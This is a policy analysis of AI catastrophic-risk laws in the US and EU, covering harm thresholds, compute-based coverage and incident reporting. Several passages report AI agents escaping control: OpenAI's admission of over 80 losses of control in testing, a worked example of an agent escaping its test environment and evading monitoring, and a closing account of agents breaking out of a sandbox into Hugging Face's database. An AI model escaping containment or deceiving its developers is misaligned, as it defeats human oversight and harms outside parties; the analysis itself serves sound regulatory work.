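The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) changes SB 53's wording in two places that matter for misuse. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone develop or release, so the hacker who directs a model step by step could now fall within the definition. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", however, so a company could dispute whether a program that finds software flaws is one. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". This would cover competent help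 below expert level if a user couldn't get it elsewhere, but exclude expert help that is publicly available.

According to CNA, Anthropic's draft has the same numbers but a shorter list of dangers, which omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In June, Anthropic (2026) had recommended a definition in line with SB 53 and asked lawmakers to prioritize four kinds of risk, including AI systems that automate AI research. Press accounts of the draft do not mention automated AI research either.

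The model bill aims to compensate victims after harm occurs. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. How the harm came about matters little for compensation, which may be why the bill doesn't need a list of causes.

The EU's definition, in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, works as a standard. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model. A voluntary code of practice is more specific,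 listing four systemic risks that developers should always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### An attack that kills 40, a mass fraud and a failed weapon

Suppose a man uses a frontier model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 40 people. That is below every number in the table, but such an attack would usually injure many more people. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. The model bill counts them separately, so the attack would also have to cause 500 serious injuries or large losses of another kind to qualify. SB 1047's "mass casualties" would probably include 40 deaths, though its drafters left that for a court to decide.

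SB 53 also defines a risk, and the harm risked may be larger than the harm that occurs. If the man had chosen a busier hour, he might have killed 80. The developer would struggle to argue that its model carried a foreseeable risk of 40 deaths but not of 51. The exact number therefore matters less for a safety plan, which addresses future harm, than for a duty or payment that depends on past harm.

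In the second case, a criminal sets a group of AI agents to work on a fraud and leaves them unsupervised. The agents phone people, imitating their relatives' voices, and take $6,000 from each of 200,000 victims, or $1.2 billion in total. Stolen money is lost property, and SB 53's list includes theft by false pretence when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the criminal reviewed the scripts every morning and chose the next day's targets, that condition might not be met, and the fraud would then fall outside the definition.

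It is harder to decide whether this is one incident or 200,000. The state could argue that it is one, because one criminal carried out one plan with one set of agents. The developer could reply that each call deceived a different person on a different day. A similar dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought in court over whether two aircraft meant one "occurrence" or two. The courts found one occurrence where the insurance terms defined it to include a series of similar causes, but a jury found two where the terms had no such definition. SB 53 also has no such definition of "incident".

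The Future of Life Institute's wording avoids the argument by adding up losses over any 12 months, provided that stolen money counts as property damage. New York's first version would also have covered the fraud, since it referred to "rights in money or property" and had no single-incident limit. Anthropic's draft would not cover the fraud, as Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out, unless the agents had also broken into computers or escaped their developer's control. In Europe, a regulator could treat the fraud as harm that spreads at scale, and perhaps as harmful manipulation, without adding up the losses.

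Suppose a man spends months following a model's instructions for a biological weapon, but nobody is hurt. Strict liability for catastrophic harm gives no one a claim, because there are no victims. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can still apply, because a foreseeable and material risk can exist even if no one ever dies.

How much a failed attempt proves depends on why it failed. If the police arrested the attacker when he already had a working culture and a means of spreading it, the developer has strong evidence that its model can help someone reach the last stage. If he failed because the model's instructions were wrong, the attempt is some evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared, although the next model may not make the same mistake. If every instruction came from a textbook, the public-information exclusion may apply no matter how close he came to succeeding.

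### Fifty deaths and $1 billion

American agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's guidance uses this figure, in 2024 prices, as the value of a statistical life. The department updates it regularly, and other agencies use somewhat different figures.

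At $13.7 million each, the 51 deaths needed to pass SB 53's threshold are valued at about $700 million, and it would take 73 deaths to reach $1 billion. The two halves of the definition would match if a life were valued at about $19.6 million, so the statute gives deaths somewhat more weight than the department does. The difference is small, given that legislators apparently chose the numbers because they were round.

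The mismatch with property damage is even larger for injuries. The department values a "serious" injury, on a medical scale, at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries are worth roughly $73 million, yet SB 53 treats them the same as a property loss of more than $1 billion. The model bill is more consistent, because its 500 serious injuries are worth about $720 million, although its 100 deaths are worth $1.37 billion.

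If 50 deaths is a high bar, $1 billion in damage is a higher one by the dollar value the government itself assigns to a death. That does not prove either threshold wrong, because a legislature may reasonably think that 51 badly injured people matter more than damaged warehouses of the same calculated value.

### Probability in words, and an attempt to put it in numbers

The American definitions are exact about severity but vague about probability. Under SB 53, a loss of $900 million is not catastrophic even if it is certain, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1.1 billion, an expected loss of $110,000, might be, depending on how "material" is interpreted. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court read SB 53 this way, a very small chance of a very deadly attack could be material,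 but the court would still have no numerical threshold for probability.

The FRONTIER Act goes slightly further and would treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. The definition contains no formula for comparing a benefit such as quicker office work with a risk such as a possible epidemic.

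Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to supply the arithmetic. Their purpose is to compare the thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards, which at present differ so much that outsiders can't easily tell who has crossed what. They measure each kind of misuse by its expected annual harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

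For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide that sum among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how many more attacks people would attempt if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and how often those extra attempts would succeed. Four of the ten kinds show how the method works.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Extra harm a year |
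|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by deceptive messages | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

All ten add up to $67.9 billion a year. To reduce that to $1 billion, a benchmark borrowed from SB 53, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use of the model to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. By the same method, ordinary safety filters leave $39.3 billion of harm, while restricting access to vetted customers leaves $0.32 billion. If the developer let anyone download the model, the $67.9 billion total would double to $135.8 billion.

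Anterola and colleagues say these figures are illustrations more than measurements. The starting figure could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would change the 1.5% to roughly 7% at the low end and 0.7% at the high end. They guessed how well each safeguard works. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six attempts out of ten, but multiplying their estimates for each stage of such an attack gives only 8.4%. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, but even if defensive AI prevented three quarters of the extra harm from the more common attacks, $30.7 billion would remain.

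A larger difficulty, which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, is that SB 53's $1 billion refers to one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a year. In their figures, the average successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten categories, and together these two account for about $10 million of the extra harm. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from high-volume, lower-skill crime such as phishing, email fraud and small-business ransomware. A law based on expected annual harm would therefore concentrate on losses like those in the $6,000 fraud, which the single-incident test may exclude.

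They propose that stronger safeguards start when a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget, rather than at a dollar threshold for cyberattacks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both do this, which no model from before 2026 had done. They write that this trigger would stand even if the harm estimates changed, so the dollar figures explain why the ability is worrying but do little to determine where the threshold should be.

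Anterola and colleagues set no working threshold for biological weapons. The formula is the same, with casualties in place of dollars, but there are almost no past attacks to base estimates on. They break an attack into stages, such as planning, obtaining materials, preparing the agent and spreading it, and multiply the chances of completing each. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and a 1% chance of completing all the later stages. A model that raises the chance of proper planning to 90% increases the overall chance of success only from 0.5% to 0.9%. The difficulty of the practical stages provides the protection, but they cite evidence that laboratory automation and AI design tools are reducing that difficulty.

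Their biological scenarios involve mass casualties, at the upper end far more than COVID-19 caused. A threshold set at that level would exclude many attacks that exceed SB 53's 50-death mark, so they suggest using it alongside the statutory figure.

### The dispute over 50 deaths

The 50-death figure became controversial in October 2026, when Politico reported on Anthropic's draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the government would have to clear an "absurdly high bar" before it could restrict a model. The blogger thezvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his argument in full. Besides meeting the 50-death figure, the catastrophe would have to be "imminent". The agency head would then have to show in detail, with no deference from the court, that no alternative would prevent it, and the judge would weigh the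 harm to the developer. Calvin objected to the combination of these conditions with the loss of state powers to block a model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and would not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. But he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. His claim about the government's other tools is hard to reconcile with the reported text, which would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model.

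The appeal to California cites the numbers correctly but is less persuasive because the two texts use them differently. SB 53 uses the 50-death figure to determine which dangers a company must plan for and publish its thinking about. Anthropic's draft also uses it to limit when the government can stop a model. A high figure does little harm in a planning duty, since a developer that prepares for an attack killing 51 people has also prepared for one killing 40. But if officials must persuade a judge that more than 50 people are about to die or suffer serious injury, the developer can contest that number.

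The blogger objects that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also notes that none of the incidents AI laboratories have recently disclosed came near those amounts. Past damage doesn't settle whether the definitions apply, however, because they concern risk, and an attack that did little damage can reveal a model capable of much more. Cimino also says that the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems. Still, the threshold could hamper officials in practice, because a developer in court would cite the small losses so far as evidence that no catastrophe was imminent.

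A high threshold may be justified for drastic powers, such as shutting down a model, because a president who disliked a company could abuse a low threshold more easily. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, accepted that it might make sense to limit shutdown powers if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. This concern supports a demanding test for stopping a model, but it doesn't justify limiting the dangers that a developer must examine in advance.

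Changing a bill's threshold also wouldn't change which dangers it lists. If Congress lowered the threshold in Anthropic's draft from 50 deaths to 10, the draft still wouldn't cover a chemical attack. According to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz has described another bill he was drafting with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the text is as narrow as that description, it would leave out cyberattacks of any size.

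## Choosing which developers and models are covered

Legislators can't use visible use to decide whom a law on rare misuse covers, as they can for a law on hiring tools. Out of a hundred models on the market, perhaps none will ever help with an attack, and experts would need weeks to test whether each one could. Legislators therefore use a coverage threshold, a quick test that picks out the models and developers that warrant closer scrutiny.

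Most of these laws define coverage by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give four reasons for using this measure. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design, and large runs are so expensive that the test mostly excludes small firms. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, but they do not claim that it measures danger.

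### Counting operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each training token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and another two trillion tokens would bring the total above it.

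Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If every parameter were active, the figure would be about 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26, far more than the dozens of trillions that Erben and colleagues say laboratories train on.

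Someone who doesn't know the model's design can estimate the number of operations used to train it by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips reach. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 32,000 chips.

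Neither method is exact. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for a model that used 1.17 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, the total includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating private training data, even data that the developer throws away, but excludes safety testing and failed experiments.

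### The tests in force and proposed

| Law or bill | Computation | Money | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None | The Commission, up or down |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, for "large" developers | The legislature |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for "large" developers | The legislature |
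| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | The Commerce Department, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, which can be before training begins. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers this. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk once the model is covered.

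The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, types of input and output, results on capability tests and number of business and individual users. *Article 52* lets a developer ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The threshold therefore gives an initial classification, which officials can correct in either direction.

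The American threshold of 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so officials cannot extend coverage to a smaller model, however dangerous it proves. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), legislators excluded all models below the computation threshold in response to SB 53's opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

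### Capable models below the threshold

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that someone monitors, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Evidence against the second condition is growing. The figures below come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

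| Model | Training operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025 was not a frontier model under American definitions. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained a larger model, and *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that outside analysts thought it had. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report before release, would not have applied to GPT-5. Singer and Phillips-Robins also note that DeepSeek's models of the time fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although American government tests found them much easier to hijack, or to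 talk out of their safeguards, than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That weakness may affect the risk of misuse as much as a model's abilities do.

Distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model with 200 billion active parameters, then uses that model to generate a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^23 in total. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is about 2.2 × 10^24, because the large model's training doesn't count towards it. The small model could acquire much of the large one's knowledge and still use less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

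The laws also ignore computation spent after training. Many models now reason at length before they answer, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the European, American and British thresholds counts this computation. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer.

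*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time computation in any measure of a model's performance. Simply adding it to the training total would not work in a statute, because the total would then measure the model's popularity. If the public used a model with 49 billion active parameters to write ten trillion tokens a day, the model would perform about 10^24 operations daily and pass 10^26 in just over three months, mostly on homework and office letters. The relevant measure for misuse is how much computation one attacker can use on one problem, and an attacker who has downloaded the model decides that amount.

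Openly released models tend to trail the best closed ones by months, and later developers can use more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, which is below the American threshold. If the later model were openly released, anyone could download it.

People who modify open models are even less likely to be covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original training computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original amount, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used,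 or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. Someone who uses 1% of the original computation to remove a model's refusals therefore has no developer duties under either law, so any precaution has to come from the original developer before release.

A developer could also hide a large training run by spreading it over many small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that a developer could pass 10^25 operations this way with $31 million of hardware, and 10^26 with $3.8 billion, while keeping each cluster too small for the registers that researchers have proposed. The developer would still have its legal duties, but a breach would be harder to detect. Thousands of organizations could afford $31 million of hardware, but few could afford $3.8 billion, so there would be few suspects for a run of the larger size.

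### Harmless models above the threshold

The definitions already exclude some harmless models. In the EU, a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, however much computation it used. American statutes cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many tasks.

Compute thresholds cause more trouble as models age. GPT-4, released in March 2023, will always be above the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, even though many later models are more capable. In 2025, Erben and colleagues argued that the threshold already caught earlier models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they recommended raising it to 10^26. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator can examine 25 models properly, but it could do little more than file the paperwork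 for 2,000.

Covering a harmless model costs much less than missing a dangerous one, but the total can be large when a threshold covers many harmless models. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year for each model and the threshold covers 100 harmless ones. To justify that expense, the law would have to prevent $200 million of expected harm a year. If the feared attack would cost $20 billion, the law would have to reduce its probability by 1 percentage point a year, which is ten times the entire 1 in 1,000 risk assumed earlier for the biological attack. A short screening test at $50,000 a model would cost only $5 million for the same 100 models. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend if crossing it leads to a brief check before the full set of duties.

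### Revenue and spending

A revenue test spares young companies the cost of compliance. It also makes some sense for ordinary harms, because a company with more revenue usually has more customers, and more customers usually means more small frauds or bad decisions. But a catastrophe may need only one user, who can choose the model with the fewest safeguards.

A company could reach 10^26 operations with less than $500 million in revenue. At 40% of top speed, the chips in the earlier example would need about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million, which investors could supply before the company had sold anything.

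Suppose a start-up has $30 million in revenue, has spent $300 million on AI in three years, and lets anyone download its model. Under New York's law, every frontier developer must publish a report before deploying a model, but only a large one must publish a safety framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The start-up is not large under either state's law or the FRONTIER Act. But its model may suit an attacker better than a large company's chatbot, because nobody can monitor the conversations or close the account.

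The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts a developer as "large" only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test. The spending test is the better guide to who is building powerful models. A laboratory that trained a frontier model, spent $3 billion on AI in three years and earned $30 million would not be "large" under the bill. If passing either test were enough, it would be. This change would not affect ordinary businesses, whatever their sales, because the tests apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to.

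New York's original bill instead covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computation, which would have included the laboratory and probably the start-up. The final law replaced this test with California's revenue test and exempted universities engaged in research. The exemption probably matters little for now, because few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, but thieves could misuse a university's model as easily as a company's.

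Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays for expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act partly uses it this way, since only the very largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization. But revenue is a poor basis for deciding which models to check for help with biological weapons, because a start-up's model could do as much damage as a large developer's.

### Keeping the threshold current

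More efficient methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a threshold meant to catch every model with a certain ability would have to fall. Erben and colleagues also give two reasons to raise a threshold: regulators can examine only so many models, and society may learn to withstand an ability that was once dangerous. The largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise quickly.

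A law about misuse has more reason to base coverage on what a model can do. An attacker needs a model that is good enough, not the best one, and a model that was good enough in 2026 will still be good enough in 2029 unless defences improve. But a law with a threshold that low would cover hundreds of older models, many of them already downloaded and impossible to recall. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after using other legal tools.

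The EU AI Act's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when technology makes this necessary. The Commission can raise or lower the thresholds without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. As of July 2026, the text still had the original threshold of 10^25, a year after Erben and colleagues advised raising it.

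California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions, and it must do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the criteria on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the definitions should let developers tell early and easily whether the law covers them, let outsiders verify this, and match federal definitions where that suits the law's purposes. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's tracking page, listed no report in August.

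Legislators had considered giving officials stronger powers. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, and the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had an agency update the definition of a covered model every year. Leaving the decision to elected legislators makes it harder for an agency to extend its own reach, but if a cheap and dangerous model appeared in February, they might take most of a year to adopt a new definition. New York's regulator can make rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes this power as covering matters such as extra reporting, which is different from changing the threshold.

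The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and set them at the level that best separates developers who present catastrophic risk from those who do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These instructions conflict, because greater efficiency usually makes smaller training runs dangerous. The official might therefore conclude that a threshold was too high but have no power to lower it.

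There are reasons to let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress may want to decide for itself whether to regulate more companies, and a developer below the threshold could plan without fear that an agency would extend the law to it. Inflation also justifies raising the revenue and spending figures from time to time. But inflation doesn't affect a count of operations, so the bill could let officials only raise the dollar amounts while letting them move the computation threshold in either direction. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from applying their own rules on safety frameworks to developers it doesn't cover.

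Erben and colleagues consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at one tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would avoid the need for a new decision each year, but companies couldn't be sure in advance whether a planned model would be covered, and a leading laboratory could affect its rivals' duties by choosing when to disclose a large run. The threshold would also rise as leading laboratories spent more, even if smaller models were becoming more dangerous. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

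### Testing capabilities instead

The main alternative is to cover any model that can do something dangerous, whatever its size or its developer's revenue. For cyberattacks, for example, Anterola and colleagues propose covering any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network. This trigger would catch a distilled model, and it could take account of run-time reasoning if the testers gave the model time to think.

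The EU Act partly does this already. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and computation is only the usual evidence of them. But the Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent might stop qualifying on this ground once newer models were more capable, although the Commission could still designate it because of its reach.

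*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues against capability tests as the main trigger because a test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. The paper wants governments to be able to halt large training runs before anyone loses control of a system, and the objection is serious for that purpose. It has less force for misuse, because the American statutes already name weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which testers can look for.

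Timing and cost are harder problems. Nobody can run the full capability test until the model exists, so a developer can't use it to find out before training whether it must prepare a safety framework or secure its computers against theft. If the law applies only to models that fail a test, someone also has to pay to test the models that pass. And a developer that wants to avoid being covered has a reason to test badly, for instance by giving the model too little time or no access to software tools.

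A workable statute would therefore have to say who runs the test, which tools and how much computation the model gets, and what result counts as dangerous. The tasks would have to stay secret, or developers could train models to fail them. The testing team would need experts in biology and computer security. The threshold for danger would need a margin for error, because an attacker may spend months finding a method that the testers missed. The statute would also have to require a new test after a major change to the model.

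A legislature could require a short test for the named dangers on every model trained with more than 10^24 or 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue, and apply the full duties to any model that did badly. Under the lower threshold, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 would both have to be tested. Very large training runs could still bring the full duties from the start, so that their developers would know their obligations before training.

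Test results could also help officials adjust the computation threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest changing it when a model reaches a given score with less computation than earlier models needed. Erben and colleagues propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for the amount of computation its developer reports, since the developer may have found a better method or reported too little. Both ideas depend on officials having comparable results for many models, including those below the current threshold, but the American statutes do not require developers of those smaller models to supply any.

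## Reporting and testing duties that work before a catastrophe

Regulators of ordinary products learn mostly from accidents. When a medical device injures patients, hospitals report the injuries, the regulator looks for a pattern, and the manufacturer changes the design. A law on catastrophic misuse can't depend on that method, because the first accident may be the catastrophe. Regulators have to learn from precursors, which are smaller failures and test results that show how a disaster could happen.

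Precursors are also easier to count than catastrophes. Many recent ones involve AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Suppose one in every 1,000 losses of control over an agent leads to a catastrophe. A developer that loses control 80 times a year then has just under an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe that year. Safeguards that cut the number to eight would reduce the chance to 0.8%. A regulator that counted only catastrophes would probably see none in either case, but one that received a report of each loss of control would notice the improvement within a year.

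The ratio of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the true ratio would change as models became more capable. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's admission to California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. That figure is not a yearly rate.

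### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all start by requiring large developers to write and publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. As Gluck sets out, the two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require developers to review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

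A large developer must also follow its framework, and the state can sue if it doesn't, but the developer still chooses what to promise. A company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised breaks the law, even though it tests more than a rival that complies by running the three it promised. Gluck notes that neither state law expressly requires any particular test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so a developer could not comply just by promising little.

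Developers must publish a summary of their assessment of a frontier model before they deploy it. A model can do harm before then, so SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries for the Commerce Department.

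These summaries may be hard to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to estimate such risks. SB 53 largely leaves the method to developers, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Nuclear engineers have had a standard approach since a 1975 study of reactor safety. They break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. This works best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is difficult for a general-purpose model.

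Combining the probabilities is difficult too. Suppose an agent can attack another company only if it escapes from its test environment, finds a working password and avoids the developer's monitoring. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance and the steps are independent, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. But an agent capable enough to escape is probably good at the other steps as well. If each of those has an 80% chance of success once the agent has escaped, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%. Two honest developers could therefore give estimates for the same agent that differ by a factor of 64, so an agency would need to see their assumptions as well as their totals.

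### Deadlines and triggers for incident reports

California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The EU uses the term "serious incident".

| Law or code | Deadline | What starts the clock | When loss of control is reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | If it causes death or bodily injury |
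| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | As SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Always |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point | If it leads to serious harm of a listed kind |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | The developer learns that its model was involved | Depends on the harm; serious cyber breaches are included |

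The American texts also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In November 2026 a panel of experts advised Governor Newsom to cut California's 15-day deadline to 48 hours and to require developers to report more kinds of incidents, according to the news site CalMatters.

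The American definitions of a critical safety incident cover the same four kinds of event: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

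Under SB 53, access to the weights is reportable only if it also leads to death or bodily injury, and the same condition appears to apply to loss of control. (Gluck's comparison adds "loss of property" to the loss-of-control item, which would make it broader.) The FRONTIER Act drops the condition from both.

If a criminal group steals a frontier model, it can remove the model's refusals and spend months using it to plan attacks. Under SB 53, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours, and the government could warn likely targets while the group was still preparing.

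### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

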